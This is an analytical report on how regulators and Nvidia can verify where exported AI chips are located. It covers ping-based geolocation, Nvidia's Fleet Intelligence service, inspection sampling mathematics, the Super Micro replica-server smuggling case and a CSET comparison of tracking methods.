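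An attacker can mislead a verifier more subtly by delaying only some replies. The chip will still be inside every correctly calculated circle, but many location programs also guess the most likely point within the area where the circles overlap, and selective delays can move that guess. IAPS cites experiments in which attackers shifted an apparent location by up to 1,000 kilometres and had a 74% chance of going undetected. A verifier should therefore base accusations on the locations the circles rule out and treat the best guess as a lead.

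### What trials have found

The most useful measurements on AI hardware come from Alpay and Alpay (June 2026). They rented cloud GPUs and compared each one's declared location with round-trip times from public landmarks, many of them in RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices. They also tested whether the same timings could rule out 11 false locations.

| Rented machine | Landmarks used | Radius of the tightest circle | False locations excluded |
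|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 168 | 79 km | 11 of 11 |
| V100 | 167 | 298 km | 11 of 11 |
| Machine declared in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | 9 of 11 |

The researchers placed the B200 within 44 kilometres of its declared data centre and the V100, an older Nvidia chip, within 270. The difference came from the distance to the nearest good landmark. For the B200, one landmark recorded a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, and that measurement alone set the 79-kilometre circle. The V100 had almost as many landmarks, but none so close.

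In the Sofia run, the machine contacted the landmarks using a type of message that networks often give low priority, which slowed the replies. The result could rule out New York but not Reykjavik. In the other two runs, the landmarks contacted the machine using a different type of message, so the larger number of landmarks was not the only reason for the improvement.

In the B200 trial, a 169th landmark recorded a round trip of less than a millisecond even though its registered position was far away. That is physically impossible, so the registered position must have been wrong. The researchers excluded the landmark by finding the largest set of measurements that agreed with one another. A government running its own network would need to be certain where its landmarks are, because an error in a landmark's position moves the whole circle.

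In these cooperative tests, the landmarks measured the time to reach an open network port on the server, and the GPU did not sign the replies. The trials therefore show how precisely landmarks can locate a server over the internet under good conditions. They did not measure how consistently an accelerator can sign a challenge, which matters just as much for the distance formula.

There have also been demonstrations on H100s. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, one used landmarks hosted on Google's cloud service. Avellar and Grunewald call the H100 prototype "rudimentary". Dorsey says the method can achieve country-level precision, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign document, claims a precision of about 50 miles (80 kilometres). None of these sources reports a measured error for the H100.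 Eighty kilometres is believable where landmarks are as close as they were to the B200, but the V100 result suggests it is optimistic elsewhere.

### How many landmarks, and at what cost

The number of landmarks depends on what the verifier wants to know. If the verifier only needs to know that chips are outside China and other restricted countries, IAPS thought several dozen landmarks would be enough for the whole world. A few landmarks could cover each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and western Europe, because most places there are far from a restricted border. East Asia, parts of South-East Asia and eastern Europe would need roughly one for each major city or subregion.

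Locating chips more precisely takes many more landmarks. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* cites research that achieved an accuracy of about 100 kilometres with 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) refers to earlier work suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. These figures are hard to reconcile, and accuracy probably depends on local networks as much as on the number of landmarks.

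Checking many chips also takes time, especially from distant landmarks. In *Selection of Landmarks for Efficient Active Geolocation* (2024), Cho, Weinberg and colleagues call this a major drawback of locating computers by round-trip time, and try to reduce the number of landmarks needed for each computer. O'Gara and colleagues list extending the method to millions of AI chips as an open question.

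Cost estimates have risen along with the size of the proposed network. In 2024, Brass and Aarne expected the system to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. They budgeted $1,500 to $3,000 to set up each server and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run it. Avellar and Grunewald now estimate up to $1 million for the firmware alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. The yearly figure matches an IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each.

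Even the highest figure is small compared with the $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips that Nvidia sold to China in one quarter. Renting cloud servers could save money, as the H100 demonstration suggests. But some cloud companies carry traffic over private networks that add delay, so the unsigned document recommends data centres with direct connections to the chip owners' internet providers.

### Satellite positioning and internet addresses

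GPS is an alternative that can be accurate to about 3 metres, but its signals are weak, and a data centre's walls and metal racks block them. Civilian GPS signals are also easy to imitate. IAPS cites one demonstration that used equipment costing about $200, and another in which researchers steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting anything wrong. Imitating the signals would be much easier for a chip's owner, who controls the building and any antenna on it.

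Some newer satellite services authenticate their signals, including one offered by Galileo, the European Union's counterpart to GPS. A receiver can confirm that such a signal is genuine, but an operator might record it in one place and replay it in another. O'Gara and colleagues say that preventing this may require a secure clock near the chip. The owner would also have to install an antenna. O'Gara and colleagues think such systems would be most useful near the borders of restricted countries, where internet timing may not be precise enough.

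An internet address is easier to check because no one has to install anything, and commercial databases match addresses to places. A proxy, a computer that passes traffic along, can disguise the address but not the travel time, so it helps to check both. If a Singapore address takes 50 milliseconds to reply to a landmark there, it is worth investigating, although congestion could explain the delay.

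Nearby mobile-phone masts or Wi-Fi routers can locate a device to within about 50 to 500 metres. Using them would typically require adding an antenna to the chip, and IAPS considers the underlying systems insecure. All these alternatives are more precise than ping-based verification when the owner is honest, but an owner can falsify their results much more easily.

### Why slow fingerprints are a problem

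A chip fingerprint would guard against a stolen device key. But Tee and Happel's program takes about 2.9 seconds to produce one, and all of that time counts as p in the distance formula.

A variation of 1%, or 29 milliseconds, corresponds to about 2,900 kilometres at fibre speed. The verifier can't tell whether those milliseconds came from computing or travel. An operator who made the program run 1.6% faster would save about 46 milliseconds, enough to hide the round trip between Singapore and Ulanqab. Tee and Happel mention overclocking, or running a chip faster than its normal speed, as one way to do this.

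Alpay and Alpay argue that their fingerprint, which measures how long different parts of a GPU take to reach its memory, would stop an operator from using a proxy. They found the pattern very stable over six hours on one GPU, but they measured it in clock cycles. A chip running at a higher clock speed completes the same number of cycles in less time, so a stable pattern doesn't guarantee a stable running time. Their test of the B200's memory layout also took about 2.5 seconds for a full set of readings.

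The program would have to run for no more than a tenth of a second to keep a 1% variation in its run time within 1 millisecond, or 100 kilometres. Tee and Happel's program takes about 30 times as long, and a shorter run would collect less data, which would probably make the fingerprint less reliable.

The verifier could instead time a quick signature and request the fingerprint separately, but the operator could then use a different machine for each. A computer in Singapore with a stolen key would answer the timed challenge, and the chip in Ulanqab would produce the fingerprint. The verifier would not notice the extra 45 milliseconds of travel in the 2.9-second run, and would wrongly record a genuine chip in Singapore.

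## What Nvidia's own software can report

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service already checks a chip's identity and estimates its location. It collects readings from the GPUs in a customer's data centres and shows them on a website, mainly so that the customer can find faults and idle machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the software could also indicate which country a chip was in. Nvidia first marketed the service as Nvidia GPU Health and made it generally available for free in May 2026. Nvidia says it covered more than 100,000 GPUs by 30 November. BIS has approved the sale of almost nine times that number to China alone.

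### What the customer installs

Nvidia's service receives data from a server only if the customer installs a program, called an agent, on it. According to Nvidia's *Inventory* page, the customer downloads the agent, creates an enrolment token (a code that admits the server to the customer's account) and runs a command that connects the agent to the service. The server appears on the dashboard one to five minutes later.

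The agent reads each GPU's power draw, temperature, clock speed, utilisation, memory use and errors. It also records the state of the server's main processor, disks, network links and software (Nvidia, 2026). The dashboard's inventory includes GPU serial numbers. Nvidia collects this telemetry for maintenance, but some of it could help to show what kind of work a chip is doing.

An operator can use the agent to monitor its GPUs without sending any of this data to Nvidia. In offline mode, the agent writes the readings to local files. It can also export them to a monitoring system that the operator runs.

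At its general release, the service supported the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Version 1.4 added two older ones, Ampere and Ada Lovelace, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes. But attestation, the signed proof of identity, works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to Nvidia's post announcing the general release. On those chips, the agent collects a signed report daily or on demand, and Nvidia's attestation service returns a pass or a fail. The release notes, which run to version 1.9, don't list attestation for Hopper as an addition.

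That leaves out the H200, the chip for which identifying individual units matters most. For an H200, the service has only the numbers the driver reports, which an operator can falsify. The gap may be temporary, since Hopper chips have the necessary hardware and an Nvidia official told Reuters in 2025 that the company was examining options for older generations.

### How it estimates location

Nvidia's software estimates location from the time delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, according to Reuters. The Nvidia official compared its precision with that of other internet-based services, which suggests it can identify a country or region rather than a building. Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location* says the software compares response times with expected values. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026)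 adds that it also uses server telemetry. The post announcing the general release does not mention timing.

How reliable the estimate is depends partly on whether the agent or an Nvidia server measures the delay. If the agent does, the operator can alter it to report any figure. The agent's code is open source, which lets customers check what it collects but also makes it easier to modify.

The timing check can also be fooled if the chip doesn't sign the reply that Nvidia times. A modified agent on a computer in Singapore could then answer the timing messages itself and forward only the attestation request to a B200 in Ulanqab. Reuters says the location feature would draw on the GPU's confidential computing capabilities, but doesn't say whether the chip would sign the timed reply.

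The dashboard also groups servers into "compute zones", which can stand for data centres, states or countries. The customer chooses each server's zone, so a server in Ulanqab can be labelled "Singapore". In Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, the customer assigns servers to zones on the website. Since version 1.4.2, the agent has supplied the zone, using a name the customer gives it during enrolment.

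The information that reaches Nvidia therefore varies a great deal in how far a verifier could trust it:

| Information | Where it comes from | What a dishonest operator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Compute zone | The operator's own label | Enter any name |
| Serial number | The driver | Alter the software to report another number |
| Power, temperature and utilisation | The agent | Alter the agent or invent the readings |
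| Attestation result | The chip's signature, which Nvidia checks | Forward the request to a chip elsewhere |
| Reply delay | Communication with Nvidia's servers | Add delay, or answer from a nearby computer if the chip does not sign the timed reply |

### Reports for auditors

Nvidia now describes Fleet Intelligence as a tool customers can use to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Starting with version 1.5, customers can request an inventory report as a PDF with Nvidia's digital signature. The signature lets an auditor confirm that the report came from Nvidia and that nobody has edited it.

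But the customer chooses what goes into an inventory report. According to the version 1.1 guide, customers can filter the report by date, compute zone, group of servers or tag. If the signed version offers the same filters, a customer that bought 1,000 GPUs and sent 200 of them to China could produce a genuine report on the other 800. To notice that 200 were missing, the auditor would need sales records showing how many GPUs the customer bought.

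The service keeps data for 365 days by default, so an auditor who asked for a full year of data could see when a batch of servers stopped reporting. A dashboard chart also shows the percentage of machines online over the past 10 days. A customer can have the service automatically remove machines that have been offline for some time, but those machines still appear in inventory reports, and the settings page records each automatic removal.

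### Back doors and kill switches

Chinese officials were suspicious of location checks before Nvidia had released any. In 2025, after American politicians began calling for such checks, China's top cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia for questioning. According to Reuters, the regulator wanted to know whether the company's products contained back doors that would let the United States bypass the chips' security features. Nvidia strongly denied that they did. Software experts said Nvidia could build location verification without weakening its chips' security.

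Nvidia answered the same worry when it announced the monitoring service that December, writing in *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management* that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or back doors. The software takes readings but cannot change how a GPU is configured or operates. Nvidia also told CNBC, in a story reposted by Vietnam Star, that neither the company nor outsiders can use the software to disable a chip. So even if Nvidia found a smuggled B200 through Fleet Intelligence, it could not use the service to switch the chip off.

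These assurances are easier to believe because customers install the service themselves, can read the agent's code and can remove it. But this also makes the service easy for smugglers to avoid, since they can remove it or never install it. A tracker that owners could not see or remove would catch more diverted chips, but it would look much more like what the Chinese regulator was asking about.

### From optional to required

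Nvidia has started requiring some customers to use Fleet Intelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, relaying a Bloomberg report of November 2026, says that computing providers in the region must register with the service if they want to become official Nvidia cloud partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it will require the service for all "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States.

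Commercial pressure may persuade companies that want to keep buying GPUs to adopt Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server supplier with a hub in Malaysia. He said his company would certainly adopt the tool if promising to do so helped its customers get approval for GPUs.

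The rule applies only to neoclouds, not to universities, ordinary companies or anyone else who runs GPUs. It also does little to constrain a front company that buys once and disappears. The announcement's passage on Fleet Intelligence gives no start date and no penalty for a provider that refuses to install the agent or later disconnects it.

### Reading silence

A diverted chip never has to contact Nvidia, so a verifier can usually expect to learn only that it isn't reporting. The more honest customers there are whose chips don't report either, the less suspicious this is.

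Suppose Nvidia has sold 10,000 chips, and smugglers have diverted 400 of them, none of which report. Suppose also that 5% of the other 9,600, or 480, don't report because they are in storage, under repair or on a network without internet access. Then 400 of the 880 chips that don't report, or 45%, have been diverted.

Now suppose that few customers have opted in and 90% of the 9,600 chips that nobody has diverted are silent. Those 8,640 chips and the 400 diverted ones make 9,040 silent chips, of which the diverted ones are now only about 4%.

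In general, if D chips are diverted and silent, H chips are not diverted, and a share s of those H chips is silent, then:

diverted share of silent chips = D / (D + sH)

| Share of the other 9,600 that is silent | All silent chips | Diverted share of silent chips | Chips cleared by reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 880 | 45% | 9,120 |
| 20% | 2,320 | 17% | 7,680 |
| 50% | 5,200 | 8% | 4,800 |
| 90% | 9,040 | 4% | 960 |

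Of all the chips, 4% are diverted. When 90% of honest owners are silent, learning that a chip is silent raises the probability that it was diverted only from 4% to 4.4%. An investigator who picked 100 silent chips at random would expect to find about four diverted ones, compared with 45 in the first case. The service also clears far fewer chips when participation is low, so the investigator has a much longer list to check.

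The example assumes that no diverted chip reports. If 100 of the 400 diverted chips reported through a relay like the one in Singapore, only 300 of the 780 silent chips in the first case would be diverted, or 38%. The verifier would also have wrongly cleared the other 100 diverted chips, which would be the larger problem.

An investigator can learn more from which GPUs stop reporting, and when, than from a single percentage. Individual GPUs break down at different times, whereas smugglers usually move whole servers or racks. If 200 GPUs from one buyer reported every day for three months and then all stopped in the same week, diversion would be a much better explanation than if they had never enrolled. But a power cut or a lawful move to another building would look the same at first, so somebody would still have to ask the owner or visit.

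Making the service compulsory for neoclouds should mean that fewer legitimate ones fail to report, so a missing report would be stronger evidence of wrongdoing. It will have less effect inside China. A Chinese company with properly licensed H200s may refuse to run American monitoring software because it shares the regulator's suspicions, and Nvidia could not distinguish its missing reports from a smuggler's.

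### Sales records and warranty returns

Nvidia's sales records also show the first buyer and usually the first delivery address, which may be in different countries. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) cites the company's accounts for its 2025 financial year, in which customers billed in Singapore provided $23.7 billion, or 18% of revenue, while shipments to Singapore came to less than 2%. At least $21 billion of the goods billed there therefore went elsewhere.

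Those figures are not evidence that the goods went to China. Nvidia explained that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoices and that the products almost always went elsewhere. Caro argues that Nvidia's business never required it to know where its chips ended up. That is fair for resales, but Nvidia must have known where it first sent the goods, or it could not have calculated the 2%. It knows much less once a distributor or server builder has sold the chip on. In its latest annual report, Nvidia acknowledges that "the end customer and shipping location may be different".

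A warranty return could fill part of that gap by linking a serial number to whoever sent the chip back, perhaps years after the first sale. If Nvidia sold a B200 to a Malaysian company and the chip came back from Shenzhen, that would be strong evidence of diversion. But the owner of a smuggled chip can pay for a private repair or throw the chip away. If a reseller handles the return, Nvidia may see the reseller's name and address instead of the user's.

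To check on chips that have not come back, Nvidia visits customers after delivery, and it says that it will continue these visits.

### Technical support for DeepSeek

A vendor can learn more from providing technical support than from making a sale, because its engineers may find out what a customer is building and on which hardware. Nvidia's work with DeepSeek is an example. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026), wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in January 2026 and described records that Nvidia had given the committee.

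Nvidia's staff helped DeepSeek make large gains in training efficiency, according to the letter. According to an internal Nvidia report, the full training of DeepSeek-V3, a model released in December 2024, took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with the 2022 export rules. Two thousand H800s would take about 58 days to provide that many GPU-hours.

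So Nvidia had the name of the customer, the model, the type of chip and the amount of computing, which is more than Fleet Intelligence would normally reveal about a training run. Nvidia need not have measured any of this, since DeepSeek published the same computing figure, in almost the same words, in its technical report on V3. The letter's passages on Nvidia's support also give no serial numbers or address for the chips.

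In the letter, Moolenaar complains that Nvidia's help to DeepSeek weakened the export controls and that DeepSeek's models later reached the Chinese military. He does not accuse Nvidia of breaking the law by helping. He writes that DeepSeek was on no American blacklist at the time, that nothing in the public record identified it as a military contractor, and that Nvidia treated it as a legitimate commercial partner. He concludes that sellers cannot reliably rule out military use by Chinese customers, even though the H200 rule requires exporters to certify that there will be none.

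Support records are likely to be much less useful for smuggled chips. DeepSeek could openly discuss its H800s with Nvidia's engineers, but a company training on smuggled B200s would have to hide the hardware from them or do without their help.

### What Jensen Huang has said about smuggling

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Caro recounts that Huang pointed to the weight of a Grace Blackwell system, nearly two tonnes, and said that buyers monitored themselves carefully. Nobody could carry such a system across a border by hand, but freight companies routinely move heavier things. Nvidia also had little means of finding evidence. It announced its monitoring service only seven months later, and a vendor that receives no reports from its chips will see no sign of diversion whether or not it is happening.

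Nvidia was still playing down smuggling in October 2026. When MIT Technology Review asked whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent it, Nvidia declined to answer directly, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). It replied that governments and the media had found only "insignificant diversion", a tiny amount compared with the computing power China already had. That is very hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's median estimate that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

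Huang gave a different account to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He had resigned on 12 November, after reports of an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips, and the board had reinstated him 11 days later. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, opened by listing smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access as ways around the controls (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang then told Scott, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged that advanced Nvidia chips were being smuggled to China.

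In his written evidence, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), Huang told senators that Nvidia had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", although he added that no company could stop smuggling alone. A year earlier, Nvidia had presented the software as a way to keep data centres running efficiently.

Huang was more guarded about what Nvidia had known. He wrote that he believed the company had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them or would divert them, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. Both statements could be true even if Nvidia's customers diverted many chips, because they concern only what Huang and Nvidia believed. The admission matters because it comes from the head of the company with the best records of chip sales, but it does little to help an investigator find the hardware.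 His written statement gives no number of smuggled chips, identifies no model and names no data centre in China.

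## Inspecting data centres and comparing the costs

An inspector who visits a data centre can examine chips that are switched off, boxed or offline, without having to trust software the owner controls. A visit is therefore the obvious next step when a group of chips stops reporting. But visits are slow and expensive. US prosecutors also allege that smugglers prepared for two visits by filling a warehouse with fake servers.

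### What an inspector does

Avellar and Grunewald describe an inspection that BIS could carry out itself or leave to accredited private auditors, although no accreditation system exists yet. It goes as follows:

1. The owner supplies the export licence, a statement of who will use the chips and for what, shipping and receiving logs, a map of the racks and a list of serial numbers.
2. The inspector arrives, with or without warning, and checks the credentials of the company's representatives.
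3. The inspector chooses serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips.
4. The inspector tests the equipment to confirm that it works.
5. The inspector examines labels and serial-number stickers for signs that someone has moved them.
6. The inspector photographs the equipment, recording the time and place, and reports which chips were present and any discrepancies.

A surprise visit gives the owner no time to borrow chips from another site or set up fakes. But the owner will know a visit is coming if it has to send in a list of chips and the names of guides beforehand. BIS could avoid this by requiring owners to keep an up-to-date list on file. It already requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from data centres in its Validated End User programme, which lets approved operators receive chips without individual licences. For other buyers, BIS mostly has licence applications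 and export filings, which total past shipments but do not show what is at a site now.

The inspector has to choose serial numbers from the list, not from the racks. A chip that has gone to China isn't in the racks being inspected, so an inspector who picks machines while walking around will only pick chips that are present.

Attestation is the best option for the working test. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a quick check of serial numbers first, then a signed reply from a powered-on chip as confirmation. The inspector should unplug the server from the network and send the challenge from a separate computer. Otherwise, a fake server could forward the challenge to the real chip in another country.

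### How many chips to check

Suppose a share f of the chips on the list has gone, and the inspector checks n of them at random. Each check has a probability of 1 − f of landing on a chip that is still there, so the probability that all n are there is (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one missing chip is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of the chips are missing, the chance that n randomly chosen chips are all present is about 0.95ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, the inspector needs 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05. That gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4, so the inspector must check 59 chips.

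The size of the site hardly matters unless it is small. An inspector would need 59 checks at a site with 10,000 chips, 57 at one with 1,000 and 45 at one with 100. The share missing matters far more:

| Share of chips missing | Checks needed at a large site for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

When only a small share of chips is missing, the number an inspector needs to check is roughly 3 divided by that share. A smuggler who removes only a few chips from each site is therefore very hard to catch by sampling. If 200 of 10,000 chips were missing, an inspector who checked 59 would still have a 30% chance of finding nothing wrong.

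The formula assumes that each check is independent, but smugglers usually take whole servers, and many servers hold eight GPUs. Reading all 64 serial numbers in eight such servers therefore amounts to only eight independent checks. If 5% of the servers were missing, eight random picks would have only a 34% chance of including one. The inspector needs to check 59 servers, and one chip in each is enough.

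It also assumes that the inspector always notices when a chip is missing. If the owner has replaced the missing chips with replicas and the inspector recognises only half of the replicas examined, the number of checks needed rises to 119. If the inspector reads only the stickers and the stickers are convincing, the inspector will not find the replicas however many chips are checked.

Honest owners will sometimes fail too. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. At that rate, if an owner's list were a year out of date, a sample of 59 would have a 23% chance of including a chip that had since been replaced. Repair records should explain most such cases, so a single missing chip is a reason to ask questions but not yet evidence of smuggling.

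### The replicas in the Super Micro case

In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to unlawfully divert servers built by Super Micro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member of the company, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang worked in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets out the allegations.

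Prosecutors allege that the men had a company in South-East Asia order the servers as if for its own use. It bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. A logistics firm then allegedly moved servers into unmarked boxes and sent them to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went between late April and mid-May 2025.

To hide this from Super Micro's compliance staff, the defendants allegedly set up thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working replicas, where the South-East Asian company was supposed to store the real ones. Some stood in a rented warehouse for a Super Micro audit in August 2025. Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker later prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes. According to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor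 pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), the indictment dates that work to December 2025 and alleges that Sun made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm, so they want inspectors to check credentials.

If the allegations are true, nearly all the real servers were gone, so almost any server the inspector picked would have been a replica. Switching one on would have exposed it, but a bigger sample would not have helped. The servers were supposedly in storage, which gave the owner a plausible reason for not running them, since a large AI server can draw about 10 kilowatts and a warehouse may not have suitable power or cooling. An inspector could have a few randomly chosen servers taken to a data centre and tested, keeping them in sight throughout.

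Prosecutors did not say in March whether either check had exposed the replicas. They released surveillance camera stills that they say show Sun and the broker preparing the replicas. A camera already running before an inspection can therefore record things the inspector never sees.

Under a deal with prosecutors, Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and to obstruct justice. He is due to be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang had not appeared in court by October. Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*), though new charges could change that date.

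The U.S. Department of Justice announced those charges on 8 December in *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). The superseding indictment, which replaces an earlier one, adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese electronics executive. According to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), prosecutors allege that Shao used his own companies to conceal that orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China. They also say one of his companies develops parts for Chinese missiles and radar. PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) describes him as allegedly working on Megaspeed's behalf.

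Sun's plea settles his own guilt, but no court has made a finding against Liaw, Chang or Shao. Super Micro is not a defendant, and it said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. In December it said it had no remaining ties to the three men charged in March and had already banned dealings with Megaspeed, according to DIGITIMES's *美超微回應AI伺服器轉運案 強調早已禁止與Megaspeed交易* (2026).

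### Video, return requests and paperwork

A regulator can avoid some of the travel by inspecting over video, asking owners to send chips in, or checking documents. Avellar and Grunewald rate each method's effectiveness:

| Method | Rating | How an owner might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Visit to the site | High | Replicas, moved labels, chips borrowed for the day |
| Short-notice return request | High | A relabelled chip, or the real one flown back in time |
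| Fixed cameras | Medium | Replicas or artificial video |
| Live video tour | Medium | Replicas or artificial video |
| Document checks | Low | Forged papers |

Fixed cameras can watch a server room continuously. Nuclear inspectors already use them, in housings that reveal tampering, and UN inspectors in Iraq used remote-controlled cameras to watch missile-engine test stands. In a live video tour, the owner's staff carry a camera while an auditor tells them where to go. The auditor can ask them to open a particular rack or hold up a code, which makes it harder to pass off an old recording as live.

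AI can now generate convincing video in real time, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend cameras that sign their footage with a secret key, much like a chip's device key. The signature shows which camera recorded the footage. They also recommend placing each camera in view of another, so that anyone who tampers with one appears on the other's recording. These measures protect the footage but can't show whether the servers in it work. The signature also doesn't show where the camera is, so an owner could move it along with the racks. Avellar and Grunewald want the footage to include location data, but the owner can fake this if the camera gets its position from GPS.

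With a return request, BIS would pick a serial number at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff would check the chip and return it, and BIS could lend the owner a replacement in the meantime. Data centres already remove faulty GPUs, so the extra work would be small. The method needs a central register of chips and their owners, and secure storage and trained staff at the embassies.

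Return requests also make it practical to sample chips across a whole country. If 5% of a country's 100,000 chips were missing, 59 requests spread among all the owners would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. An inspector might have to visit dozens of sites to check the same sample.

The 48-hour deadline may be too long, though. A flight from Hong Kong to Singapore takes about four hours, so a smuggler could easily bring back a single chip in time. Avellar and Grunewald suggest making owners use an established courier, whose records would show where it collected the package. But a smuggler could carry the chip across the border and then call the courier. A shorter deadline would make this harder, as would asking for several chips at once. The embassy would still have to switch each chip on, because a moved sticker could deceive its staff as easily as it could deceive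 a warehouse inspector.

In a document check, an auditor uses paperwork to trace a sample of chips from the manufacturer to the data centre. The auditor first checks that the licence, invoice, purchase order and end-use statement agree on the parties, quantities and destinations. The auditor then compares these documents with the carrier's tracking data, the bill of lading (the carrier's record of the cargo) and the warehouse's receiving log. AI could do much of this work, which would make it cheap to check many shipments.

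But a forger can make false documents fully consistent with one another. The alleged Super Micro scheme relied on false records as well as replicas. In August 2026, Taiwan indicted nine people, reportedly including a senior manager at Nvidia and two Super Micro employees, for allegedly helping forge documents to hide exports of AI servers to China, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). An auditor therefore learns most from records the suspect didn't write, such as a carrier's tracking log. Avellar and Grunewald expect document checks to work only against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication.

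### Trackers hidden in shipments

Investigators can also track chips in transit. Reuters reported in August 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge, that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in selected shipments of advanced chips they considered likely to be diverted to China. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes the report.

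Trackers can locate chips during shipping, when other methods work worst. A boxed chip can't reply to a landmark server, and an inspector may reach the declared destination after the shipment has been sent elsewhere. A tracker with a working radio and battery can show the detour as it happens, without the buyer's cooperation.

A tracker shows only its own location, however, and someone can separate it from the chips. If smugglers moved servers into unmarked boxes, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case, a tracker in the original packaging would have stayed behind. A tracker inside the server would have gone with it, but metal casing can weaken its signal and a careful smuggler may search for it. Its battery will also run out eventually. Trackers are therefore better for investigating particular suspects than for routinely checking every chip, and their value depends on smugglers not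 knowing which shipments contain them.

### The CSET study

In October 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Tracking AI Chips*, which compares the available ways to verify where a chip is. Feldgoise explained the results in an interview with Tavenner.

They judged each method by whether it was verifiable (a regulator can confirm the result), accurate (the result is close enough to the truth to be useful), secure (cheating is hard) and repeatable (the check can be run again). These criteria exclude methods that work only when owners are honest, such as GPS.

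The study sorted methods into five categories:

- physical inspections
- mail-in inspections, in which the owner sends the chip to the inspector
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation mechanisms, which use satellites, the networks a chip connects to, or pings

Only physical inspections and ping-based location verification met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability. The researchers recommend that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria.

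CSET considers mail-in inspections of chips insufficiently secure, whereas Avellar and Grunewald rate random requests to return chips by mail as highly effective. They may disagree partly because they apply different standards, since Avellar and Grunewald consider a method useful if it makes cheating expensive, even if cheating remains possible. The 48-hour deadline and the risk that labels are moved are good reasons for CSET's caution. An embassy would address much of CSET's objection by requiring a powered-on chip to sign a challenge and setting a deadline of a few hours.

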